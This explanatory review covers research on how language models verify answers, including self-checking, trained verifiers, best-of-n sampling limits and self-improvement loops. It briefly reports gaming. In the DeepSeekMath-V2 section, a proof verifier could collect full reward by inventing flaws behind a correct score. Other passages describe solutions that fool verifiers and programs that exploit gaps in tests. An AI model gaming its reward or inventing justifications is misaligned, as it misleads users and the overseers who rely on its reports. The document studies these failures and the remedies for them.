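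The generator's strength mainly affected how often verifiers caught wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared generators on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the drop isn't just due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weaker models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic slips or stop before giving a final answer. Stronger models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

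A drop of this size can remove nearly all the benefit of filtering. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its right answers. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, 63% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 3 points.

Filtering answers can bring a weak generator close to a stronger one. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

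A more capable verifier helped most reliably on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of a verifier's two success rates levelled off at around 65% as verifiers became more capable. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. All these verifiers are now well behind the leading models, so 65% is not a limit on what verifiers can achieve. The effect of generator strength is more likely to persist, since Zhou and colleagues also found it with two reasoning models as verifiers.

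### Reasoning models as their own verifiers

If a strong model's errors are hard for other models to detect, they may be even harder for the model itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models and nine benchmarks to compare how models check their own answers, those of other models in their family (a series of related models, such as Qwen3), and those of models from other families. They calculated the filtering gain as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the generator's accuracy.

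Lu and colleagues found that for the strongest families they tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked another family's answers. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models gained more, in relative terms, from checking themselves. The results may differ because Song and colleagues tested older models that had not been trained to reason before answering. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from self-checking in the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

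Lu and colleagues suspect that the newer models already check themselves while answering. They searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the two older families. If so, some of the benefit of checking is already included in the accuracy before filtering, and a second check by the same model adds little. A small filtering gain then doesn't mean that the model is a poor judge. (The phrases show that a model wrote as if it were checking, not that the check was any good.)

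Training in reasoning also seems to change how a model judges. Lu and colleagues compared models from the two Qwen families before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers. Their gain from checking themselves therefore fell, while their gain from checking other families rose. The researchers also found that the more similar two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted.

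*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had every model judge wrong answers from every model. It found that models favoured their own errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how readily verifiers accepted each generator's errors. The adjustments were meant to rule out two other explanations, that a model is lenient with everyone or that its errors would fool any verifier. The paper mentions shared blind spots and a familiar answer style as possible causes of the preference.

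A verifier's mistakes can still be correlated with the generator's when the two come from different model families. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the problems found in two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both, and by 37–46% when two different models did. A second model therefore found some new problems, but many were the same. The paper also cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, independent random errors would match a third of the time. The overlap was larger among more accurate models, so the advantage of switching families may shrink as models improve.

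Training can also improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained specifically to judge their own solutions, even small ones, became much more accurate at judging them, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. Models may therefore check their own work poorly partly because developers haven't trained them specifically to do it.

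### Facts that a model recognizes but cannot recall

The kind of task matters as well as the model. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, satisfiability and Sudoku than on questions that depend on knowledge. (They also found smaller gains on multiplying matrices, and say that checking a product offers no shortcut. Freivalds' random check is one, but it saves little on small matrices, and a model would have to think of using it.)

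Song and colleagues predicted that facts would be a difficult case, because a model that never learned a fact can't produce or check it. They tested this on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 29% of them correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter model answered 41%. Filtering changed the accuracy of every Qwen-2 model by less than one percentage point.

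Yet Davidson and colleagues found a clear gap for facts. They distinguish it from computational gaps, which complexity theorists study in problems like Sudoku, and from aesthetic gaps, such as the difference between recognizing great prose and being able to write it. Aesthetic gaps are hard to measure because there is no objective standard. Facts have clear right answers, and researchers can trace a model's knowledge of a fact to particular sentences in its training text.

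Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts so that they could control the sentences the models learned from. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. During training, they regularly tested whether the models could name the cure, accept the right cure and reject a wrong one. The models learned to judge cures before they learned to name them, so a gap opened early in training. For most models, it narrowed as training continued.

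When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

In another test, the researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each question had a new answer. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when judging, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Nothing in their training indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

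Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns with real facts in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people have written about them. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. For somewhat better-documented facts, they could verify the answer but often couldn't produce it. For well-documented facts, they could do both. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve either ability overall.

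For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. These figures overstate the gap, because random guessing would average 50% at judging but would almost never produce a right score. A model that judged some scores reliably and guessed on the rest would need to judge 68% reliably to average 84%. After this correction, judging is still about 18 points ahead of producing.

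Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions because models had seen the facts in it often enough to both produce and verify them. This can't be the whole explanation, since even the largest Qwen-2 model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The explanation could still hold for the questions the model answered correctly, if the model had rarely seen the facts behind the others.

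The two studies also tested different candidates. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave models a right answer and a wrong one to judge, while Song and colleagues had models judge only their own answers. For example, a model might recognize Canberra as the capital of Australia but answer "Sydney" in all 128 samples. It can pass Davidson and colleagues' test, but its filtering gain is zero because there is no right answer to keep. Even if a few samples are right, the wrong ones are errors that the model itself was likely to make, which may make them harder for it to reject than someone else's wrong answer. A model that cannot usefully filter its own guesses can therefore still help check a fact that a user brings to it. Testing best-of-n on Davidson and colleagues' invented facts would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference, but they did not do this.

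## Trained verifiers and the limit they set on repeated sampling

A language model trained only to answer questions may judge answers poorly, so developers often train a model specifically as a verifier. In the basic method, they sample solutions to many problems, label each solution right or wrong, train a model to predict the labels, and use its predictions to rank new solutions.

### Learning from right and wrong solutions

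Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied this recipe at OpenAI to GSM8K, the set of school-level problems that they released with the paper. They started from GPT-3 models and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a generator on 7,500 problems with written solutions, going through them twice.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each problem, or 750,000 in all.
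3. Label a solution right if its final answer matches the answer key, and wrong otherwise.
4. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.

For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier, without an answer key, picked the one it rated most likely to be right.

The generator and verifier, with 6 billion parameters each, together solved slightly more test problems than a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same solutions did with one attempt per problem. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain with a thirtyfold increase in model size. By a rough count, though, writing 100 solutions with the small generator and reading them with the small verifier takes seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model.

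The generator was trained for only two passes because further passes made its solutions too alike. With more training, its first attempts kept improving, but a set of 100 attempts became less likely to include a correct one for the verifier to choose.

The verifier may not have checked the reasoning closely. Its training labels came from final answers, so a solution with two errors that cancelled out was labeled correct. A verifier much smaller than the generator still helped considerably, which Cobbe and colleagues take as a sign that verifiers often relied on coarse rules of thumb.

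### Verifiers that reason before giving a verdict

A discriminative verifier outputs only a score, so it can't write out its reasoning before judging a solution. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to write a step-by-step check and then answer whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "Yes". A written check can contain mistakes, so the researchers usually sampled 32 checks of each solution and averaged the scores.

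In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution treated $10 as the price of both services together, so it counted $8 for the two instead of $16. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price of the bundle and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

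Such training needs written checks as examples. The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them and kept those whose verdict matched the label. This filter is weak alone, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time, even when the reasoning is nonsensical. So they also gave Gemini another solution with the right final answer, which made errors easier to locate. They did not give the verifier these reference solutions.

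The researchers trained both kinds of verifier on GSM8K alone, then had them choose among solutions to other mathematics questions:

| Questions | Single attempt | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

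Both verifiers helped, and reasoning added most on the harder questions. Generative verifiers that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning did about as well as discriminative ones, so the extra gain seems to come from the written reasoning. Training also mattered, because the trained verifiers had at most 9 billion parameters but chose better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that the researchers had only prompted to judge.

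On the harder MATH benchmark, the generative verifier matched the discriminative verifier's results with about five solutions instead of 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. It wrote 32 checks for each solution, or about 160 in total, so the method reduced the work of solving but increased the work of checking.

### A verifier for proofs, and a check on its criticisms

Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that models trained on final answers often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. They therefore had mathematicians score model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one that was fundamentally flawed.

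The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and then score it. If the mathematicians' score was s and the verifier's was s′, its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it kept to the required format. But a verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. People who asked it what was wrong with the proof would then get a false answer.

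To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that judges the verifier's criticisms. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the flaws they described were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these grades, and the researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade, so a correct score supported by invented flaws received little reward.

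The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both provided part of the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to produce analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and mathematicians took longer to label new proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced them in the last two rounds of training with an automatic procedure:

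1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the flaw stands if most reviews confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis turns up a genuine flaw, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

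Christiano claims that people can confirm a reported flaw more easily than they can find it. This procedure relies on the same advantage, but a model does the confirming. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it.

### Weighting verifiers without an answer key

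Developers who can't train a good verifier may have several mediocre ones. The simplest way to combine them is to average their scores, but this gives bad verifiers the same weight as good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 open reward models and judges whose success rates at picking right answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weights learned from a large set of labelled answers beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 points. Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights with almost no labels.

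It estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose verifiers A, B and C judge correctly 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, whether an answer is right or wrong. If they make mistakes independently, A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Someone who knows only these three agreement rates, and that each verifier is right more than half the time, can work backwards to the three accuracies.

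The accuracies then determine how much each vote counts. If A accepts an answer while B and C reject it, the odds that it is right are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5,

or 60%. A majority vote would have rejected it. Weaver applies the same idea to many verifiers with unequal error rates, after turning their scores into yes-or-no votes and dropping the least reliable verifiers. It still uses labels for 1% of the questions, to estimate how many answers are right.

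Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered each question 100 times. The questions came from MATH, GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), and two sets of exam questions from many subjects.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
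| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| At least one right answer among 100 | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The average selection shortfall, which is the last row minus the method's own row, was 19.7 points for choosing the most common answer and 4.2 points for Weaver. Weaver's average score was also slightly higher than the 86.7% that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, averaged with a single answer.

The assumption that verifiers err independently is doubtful, since models tend to make the same mistakes. If several verifiers share a bias, Weaver will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that additional verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

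### Answer keys with missing answers

A model can also write the verifier in advance, as a list of acceptable answers or a set of tests. If a list of words meaning "happy" leaves out "content", the verifier will reject "content" every time.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues found that such omissions were the main error in model-written lists. They also examined 43,227 scored items from a system in everyday use, where omissions from the answer keys outnumbered wrong inclusions ten to one. A model decided what counted as an error in those items, so this ratio is less certain than the figures from lists with an exact rule.

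Model-written tests for computer programs failed in a similar way. When models wrote the tests in one go without reasoning, only about a fifth to two fifths of correct programs passed. The rest often failed because the tests imposed requirements that were not in the specification.

Chen and colleagues tried discarding every set of tests that rejected a program already known to be correct. The surviving tests rejected at most 5% of correct programs, down from 58–92%, but only 5–39% of the sets survived. To recover more sets, the researchers kept the model's inputs, ran the correct program on them, and used its outputs as the expected ones. This gave 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable sets, which still caught at least 94% of wrong programs. The models were evidently good at choosing inputs that expose errors but often predicted the wrong outputs for them.

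Both remedies need a correct program to start with, so they help a developer grade many attempts at a solved problem, but they don't help in using the tests to find the first solution.

### How often 10,000 attempts include a right one

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000, and over 99.99% in 10,000. A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over its questions. It rises gradually with k because the questions differ in difficulty, and the harder ones are likely to be solved only after many more attempts.

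*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, for up to 10,000 attempts. For most models and tasks, pass@k followed a curve of the form exp(ak^b), where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The smallest models sometimes gained most. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000.

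These extra right answers are useful only if the verifier can pick them out. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs on one attempt and 56% within 250, when the best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. A suite of tests identified the successful fixes. There was no such check for the MATH benchmark. Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

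The bug-fixing experiment used the same tests to select fixes and to grade them, so any wrong fix that passed counted as a success. Unless the tests are a perfect verifier, the results overstate how many bugs the model fixed.

### The ceiling on sampling until the verifier accepts

Suppose a generator answers one question repeatedly until a verifier accepts. Each answer is right with probability p. The verifier has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. Each attempt can then end in three ways:

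- The answer is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability pt.
- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The verifier rejects the answer, and the generator tries again.

A rejection changes nothing about the next attempt. The chance that the accepted answer is right therefore depends only on the first two probabilities:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that the verifier will accept something, but not that what it accepts is right. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the results are:

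| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the accepted answer is right | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 9.3 |

The verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, here 9. At p = 1%, this raises the odds only from 1:99 to 1:11. For the accepted answer to be right 90% of the time, t/f would have to be almost 900, so the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,000.

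A low true positive rate mostly means the generator needs more attempts. If t and f both fall by half, the ceiling stays the same and the generator needs twice as many tries. More tries don't help if the verifier rejects every right answer the generator can produce, as an incomplete answer key may do. If f is zero and the verifier sometimes accepts right answers, the ceiling is 100%. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to this.

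The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p, t and f stay the same. This can be reasonable for a single question, but not for a whole benchmark. Suppose the generator is right 50% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the rest, with the same verifier. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 75% are right. Only 34% of those accepted on the fifth attempt are right, because most of the easier questions already have an accepted answer by then. Late acceptances are therefore less trustworthy, even though no question has become harder.

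### Weak programmers and incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which accepted programs were right. One program, which had to return the positive numbers from a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

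Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. Such a model could not match GPT-4o by sampling until a program passed the tests, even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. But the ceiling formula predicts part of the difference even if the tests catch every model's errors equally well. If the tests accept all correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, the programs that pass are correct 81% of the time for a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts, and 99% of the time for one that succeeds on 90%. Repeated sampling then can't raise the first model's accuracy above 81%, which is less than the 90% the second model gets from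 a single attempt.

The number of attempts worth making also depends on the harm from accepting a wrong program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a model one point if the accepted program was right, subtracted a penalty if it was wrong, and gave nothing if no program was accepted. Even though the score ignored computation, the best limit with a penalty of four points was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

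These models are now far behind the leading ones, and a subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. The exact limits are therefore weak evidence about current systems. But the argument applies to any generator whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### Ranking answers instead of accepting the first

A verifier that gives scores can compare all the answers before choosing one. The ceiling formula then no longer applies directly, because a larger sample lets the verifier choose more selectively. The result depends on which answers get the highest scores. More samples keep improving it if only right answers score highest, but if a few wrong answers outscore them, a large enough sample will probably contain one, and the verifier will choose it.

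Cobbe and colleagues found that their small verifier chose better answers as the number of sampled solutions rose from a few to 400, then worse ones as it rose to 3,200. They attributed the decline to solutions that happened to fool the verifier. Such solutions could explain the decline even if they are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong but outscores every right answer, a sample of 100 includes such an answer 10% of the time, and a sample of 3,200 includes one 96% of the time.

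They also found a partial remedy, which was to let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions it was best to let the top three to five vote, and with 3,200 about the top 30. A wrong solution that fools the verifier then wins only if enough others reach the same wrong answer. (Training a generator to raise its score makes such solutions much more common than random sampling does.)

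### Dividing computation between solving and checking

The ceiling limits what more attempts can achieve with a given verifier, but computation can also improve the verifier. One way is to require several checks to approve the same answer. If two checks make independent mistakes, the chance that both accept a right answer is t², and the chance that both accept a wrong one is f². With p = 1%, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and with no further checks after a rejection, the average costs are:

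| Checks that must all accept | Attempts | Attempts and checks together | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 | 8% |
| 2 | 56 | 117 | 45% |
| 3 | 121 | 257 | 88% |

Stricter checking requires more attempts as well as more checks, because the verifier also rejects more correct answers. But with only one check per answer, no number of attempts would have raised the 8%.

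For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues had their model write 64 proofs of each problem and check each proof 64 times, which made 4,096 checks per problem in the first round. The model then revised the most promising proofs to address the flaws the checks reported, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

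Requiring a proof to pass 64 checks can turn a poor detector of flaws into a good one. If each check has an independent 5% chance of detecting a certain flaw, a proof with that flaw passes all 64 checks 4% of the time. But false alarms add up in the same way. If each check has a 1% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the proof passes all 64 only about half the time.

Running a verifier repeatedly can't expose a flaw that it misses every time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers helped more than rerunning the same ones. By contrast, when Llama 3.3 70B checked its own 100 answers, its accuracy on each benchmark stayed within a percentage point of that of its first answers.

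Using many verifiers takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite studies in which verification took 10 to 128 times as much computation per question to beat a majority vote. In their own experiments, majority voting stopped improving at around 4 to 8 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), while Weaver kept improving up to 512. When computation is limited, it can therefore make sense to use all of it to generate answers and take a majority vote.

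Checking takes less computation if a small model can learn the combined verdicts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a verifier with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance, and the computation for 100 answers fell by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs. They trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, so the result doesn't show that a verifier this small would work on other kinds of questions.

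## Training on a verifier's verdicts, and which tasks AI masters first

Best-of-n has to pay for many answers and many checks each time someone asks a new question. Developers can avoid this by training the generator on answers that a verifier has accepted, so that its first attempt is more likely to be good. When the same model produces and judges the answers, this is self-improvement. Song and colleagues describe the usual loop:

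1. Sample many answers to each question in a training set.
2. Have the current model score every answer.
3. Keep the answers that score above a threshold.
4. Train the model to make the kept answers more likely, then start again with the new model.

Developers can use reinforcement learning, which gives higher-scoring answers more weight instead of discarding the low-scoring ones. They usually add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one.

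The loop works only if the sampled answers differ in quality, the scores reflect that quality, and the retrained model reproduces the kept answers faithfully. If it reproduces them perfectly, one round raises accuracy by exactly the filtering gain.

The verifier in the first section accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it kept those error rates, three rounds of training on the answers it accepts would raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 75%, 93% and then 98%. This holds only if the verifier makes new, random mistakes in every round. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the first round removes every error it can detect, so the second changes nothing.

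### Sharpening

Training a model on its own output can't add information it didn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) that it can still make the model's knowledge easier to use. They call this sharpening, which means shifting probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. If r(y | x) is the model's own score for answer y to question x, a fully sharpened model always gives the answer with the highest r.

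The simplest such score is the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer. This is easy to compute for a given answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely word at each step, can miss it. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Since" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. The most likely continuation after "Since" has a probability of 30%, so that whole answer has a probability of 18%. After "Let", one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that whole answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with "Since", so it misses the more likely answer.

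The most probable answer is useful only if it tends to be right. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. For every model and task they tried, the most probable of 50 sampled answers was right more often than a single random sample. It didn't always beat greedy decoding, partly because short answers tend to be more probable and to leave out useful reasoning.

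They then trained two small models on the most probable of 50 answers to each question. Compared with greedy decoding before training, accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms for Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH benchmark, by 12% on a set of logic questions and by 2% on GSM8K. For Mistral-7B on MATH it rose by 9%, with a wide margin of error. These figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, because the researchers picked combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best result during training.

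This kind of training also requires a model that already gives good answers fairly often. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse of the probability that the model gives the best answer, so learning an answer that it gives once in a million attempts is impractical. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this limit, but only under further assumptions about the model.

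Sharpening can also make a model worse on some questions while improving its average. Suppose it scores answers by how often it gives them, and that there are two questions:

| | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Right after full sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 40% | 5% | 100% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 50% | 0% |

Sharpening raises average accuracy from 35% to 50%, but the model can no longer answer the second question correctly, however many attempts it makes. Before sharpening, 20 attempts at each question would almost certainly have included a right answer.

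### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gain from filtering fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. On MATH, this took four rounds.

Song and colleagues also measured pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter model. It rose from round to round for small k, meaning the model was more often right within a few attempts. But it fell for large k, so the model had lost some right answers that it used to give occasionally. They suggest that the model could not recognize rare right answers and settled on wrong ones instead.

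In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the filtering gain because they also learned to write answers in the format the benchmark required. Anyone who compared only the scores before and after training would have mistaken the extra improvement for better reasoning.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the levelling-off with two equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v its average uncertainty about the answers it selects after judging several. Lower uncertainty stands for greater capability. They assume that both fall at rates proportional to a quantity E, which grows with the gap U_s − U_v:

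dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE.

They also assume that α is larger than β, so the ordinary answers improve faster than the selected ones and gradually catch up. If E is k times the gap, the gap shrinks exponentially, in proportion to e^(−k(α−β)t). By the end, U_s has fallen by α/(α − β) times the initial gap. If α is three times β, for example, the ordinary answers improve by one and a half times the initial gap and the selected answers by half of it, which makes them equal. In the full model, the two can also stop improving before they meet.

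Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the small Phi-4-mini model's uncertainty over ten rounds of training. This is weak support for the equations, because many processes that slow down would produce similar curves, and Sun and colleagues assumed the equations instead of deriving them from how the models learn. Uncertainty is also a poor measure of capability, since a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. Accuracy did also improve, though, from 30% to 45% on the MATH questions used for training.

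Their model predicts that help from outside raises the limit, and that it hardly matters when the help arrives. To test this, they replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They added these in the first round, in the eighth, or evenly throughout:

| Accuracy on training questions | Before training | Own answers only | With DeepSeek-V3's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
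| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 45.8–46.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 51.3–53.5% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.4–88.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.2–88.3% |

Timing made little difference. The outside answers helped only on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was right 60% of the time, well above either small model. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 was right 91% of the time, and the small models had nearly reached that level by themselves.

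### Training with an answer key

An answer key or a test suite can reject a wrong answer even when the model is confident in it. Song and colleagues repeated their GSM8K experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with two other verifiers. When they used the correct answers to filter the model's solutions, pass@k no longer fell at large k. It still fell when the 72-billion-parameter model did the filtering, because the larger model accepted some wrong answers and the smaller one converged on them.

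This was one experiment with one small model, so it doesn't show that training with an answer key always preserves variety. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied. A perfect key also can't help with a question the model never answers correctly.

Developers need the answer key only during training. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post, points out that without the key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem. Developers hope that a model trained on thousands of problems with keys will also solve problems without them. They can therefore use this method even where nobody could easily check the model's answer to a new question.

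A gap between judging and producing may also explain why reinforcement learning can work better than imitation, in which a model learns to copy examples of good answers. Motwani and colleagues note that a verifier can be simpler to learn than a generator and so need fewer examples. They cite Swamy and colleagues for the claim that this gap appears when developers fine-tune language models. For instance, a few finished Sudoku grids might be enough to teach a model that no digit repeats in a row, column or box, but far too few to teach it to solve new puzzles by imitation. Once the model has learned the rule, it can practise on any number of puzzles and use the rule to reward each correct grid.

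This seems to conflict with a point in *Rethinking Verifiability*, that a few lines of code can turn any verifier into a generator by trying every possible answer until one passes. The shortest program that produces right answers is therefore never much longer than the shortest one that checks them. But such a generator could run for longer than the age of the universe. The argument for reinforcement learning holds only if the verifier is simpler than any generator that answers in a reasonable time, which is plausible for Sudoku but much less obvious for tasks such as recalling facts.

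### Verifier's law

Jason Wei generalizes from this kind of training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His law holds that the easier it is to verify a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
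- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most from many small adjustments, each based on a lot of information. A continuous reward helps because it gives credit for partly correct attempts. It isn't essential, though, since a model that gets 30% of its attempts right can still learn from how those differ from the rest.

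Preparation, such as writing an answer key, can provide several of these properties, but sometimes it helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, Wei notes, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure ones.

The law depends on how easy an answer is to check, not on whether checking is easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, but a computer does it instantly, so the task has the first four properties and is easy to train on. Reviewing a conference paper takes far less time than writing one, but is still far too slow to train on. A large generator–verifier gap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of training Wei describes.

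The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar claim in *Verifiability*. He argues that earlier software automated tasks that people could specify step by step, whereas AI automates tasks that it can practise. To practise, the system must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and receive a reward for each one from an automatic process.

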